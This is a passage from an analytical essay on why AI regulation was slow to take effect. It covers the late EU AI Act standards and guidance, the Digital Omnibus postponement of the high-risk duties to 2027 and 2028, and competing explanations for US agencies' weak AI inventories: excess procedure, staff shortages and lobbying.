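National governments were also slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies and the arrangements for checking products. The Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on high-risk systems, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*, which cites the news site Euractiv. Companies that prepared early risked building a compliance system that the standards later made obsolete, while those that waited risked missing the deadline for compliance.

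The first standard covers quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its systems compliant. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, three weeks before the high-risk duties were to begin. It appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, ten weeks after the planned start of those duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In late July, standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

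By then the EU had postponed the duties. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
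| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards and national arrangements as reasons for the amendments. Each body involved could defend most of what it did. Yet for 16 months, people rejected by a hiring system will lack protections that lawmakers had promised for August 2026. Postponement was probably still better than enforcing duties that few companies knew how to meet.

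### Too much procedure, too few people, or lobbying

Pahlka and others who blame procedure can point to how much of it there is. According to GAO, by July 2025 the federal government had 94 AI requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it, and ten oversight and advisory groups. Rules also obstruct one another, as they did at Schiphol. When Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes treated groups fairly, 21 of the 25 agencies in one study reported serious problems with data. Pahlka traces these problems largely to older laws that protect privacy and limit paperwork. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC dropped a vote from their own procedure, evidently because they thought the procedure was slowing them down.

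But the Small Business Administration had too little procedure. FedScoop reported that GAO advised the agency to write down who was responsible for reporting its AI uses and how, and that the agency agreed. The Stanford findings also suggest that more procedure can help, since a simple list of the agencies each order covered would have removed one excuse for doing nothing.

Lawrence and colleagues put more weight on a shortage of skilled staff and committed leaders. They cite an estimate that 60 per cent of new machine learning PhDs in 2020 went into industry and less than 2 per cent into government. More recently, GAO found that talent gaps are among the obstacles agencies face when they buy AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*. Smith, writing about the standards committee, also mentions limited resources.

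This explanation fits some failures better than others. Testing a fraud detector or writing a cybersecurity standard takes a lot of technical skill, but listing the AI an office uses takes little. The Energy Department runs national laboratories with dozens of AI projects, so a lack of expertise can hardly explain why it wrote "None". The agencies that responded after the Stanford findings came out more likely did so because somebody senior had started to pay attention than because they had hired many experts. Lawrence and colleagues did not measure how many experts each agency had, and they acknowledge rival explanations. For instance, agencies may have given little weight to an order that President Trump signed in December 2020, weeks before he left office.

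Hiring procedures can also cause the shortage of technical staff. In 2017 Jack Cable beat about 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, and the team that ran it encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer who did not understand his technical CV rejected him, and he was advised to sell computers in a shop for a few years first. Personnel staff screened applicants alone because they wanted to keep bias out of hiring. Many officials also wrongly believed that the law forbade experts from assessing applicants. Cable got the job only after senior people intervened several times.

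The third explanation is that companies wanted the European rules delayed or weakened, and succeeded. The evidence for this is weaker but not negligible. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* states that the amendment spared machinery makers from double regulation after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The amendment also softened the duty to make sure that staff understand AI, on the grounds that it burdened smaller firms. A case before the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, shows that a critic had pressed the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts on the AI committee.

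None of this shows that companies delayed the standards on purpose. The standards really were late, and companies that wanted legal certainty had reason to want them sooner. The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which is some reason to doubt that industry wrote it. Lobbying probably explains some of the exemptions better than it explains the delay.

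The final law sets fixed start dates for the high-risk duties, which at least removes one incentive to delay the standards. The Commission had first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with a latest possible date, so committee members who disliked the duties could have postponed them up to that date by prolonging the discussions. Now, companies that delay the remaining standards will only leave themselves less time to prepare. If those standards are late again, even without a formal vote to slow them down, a shortage of people able to write them will be a more likely explanation than deliberate delay.
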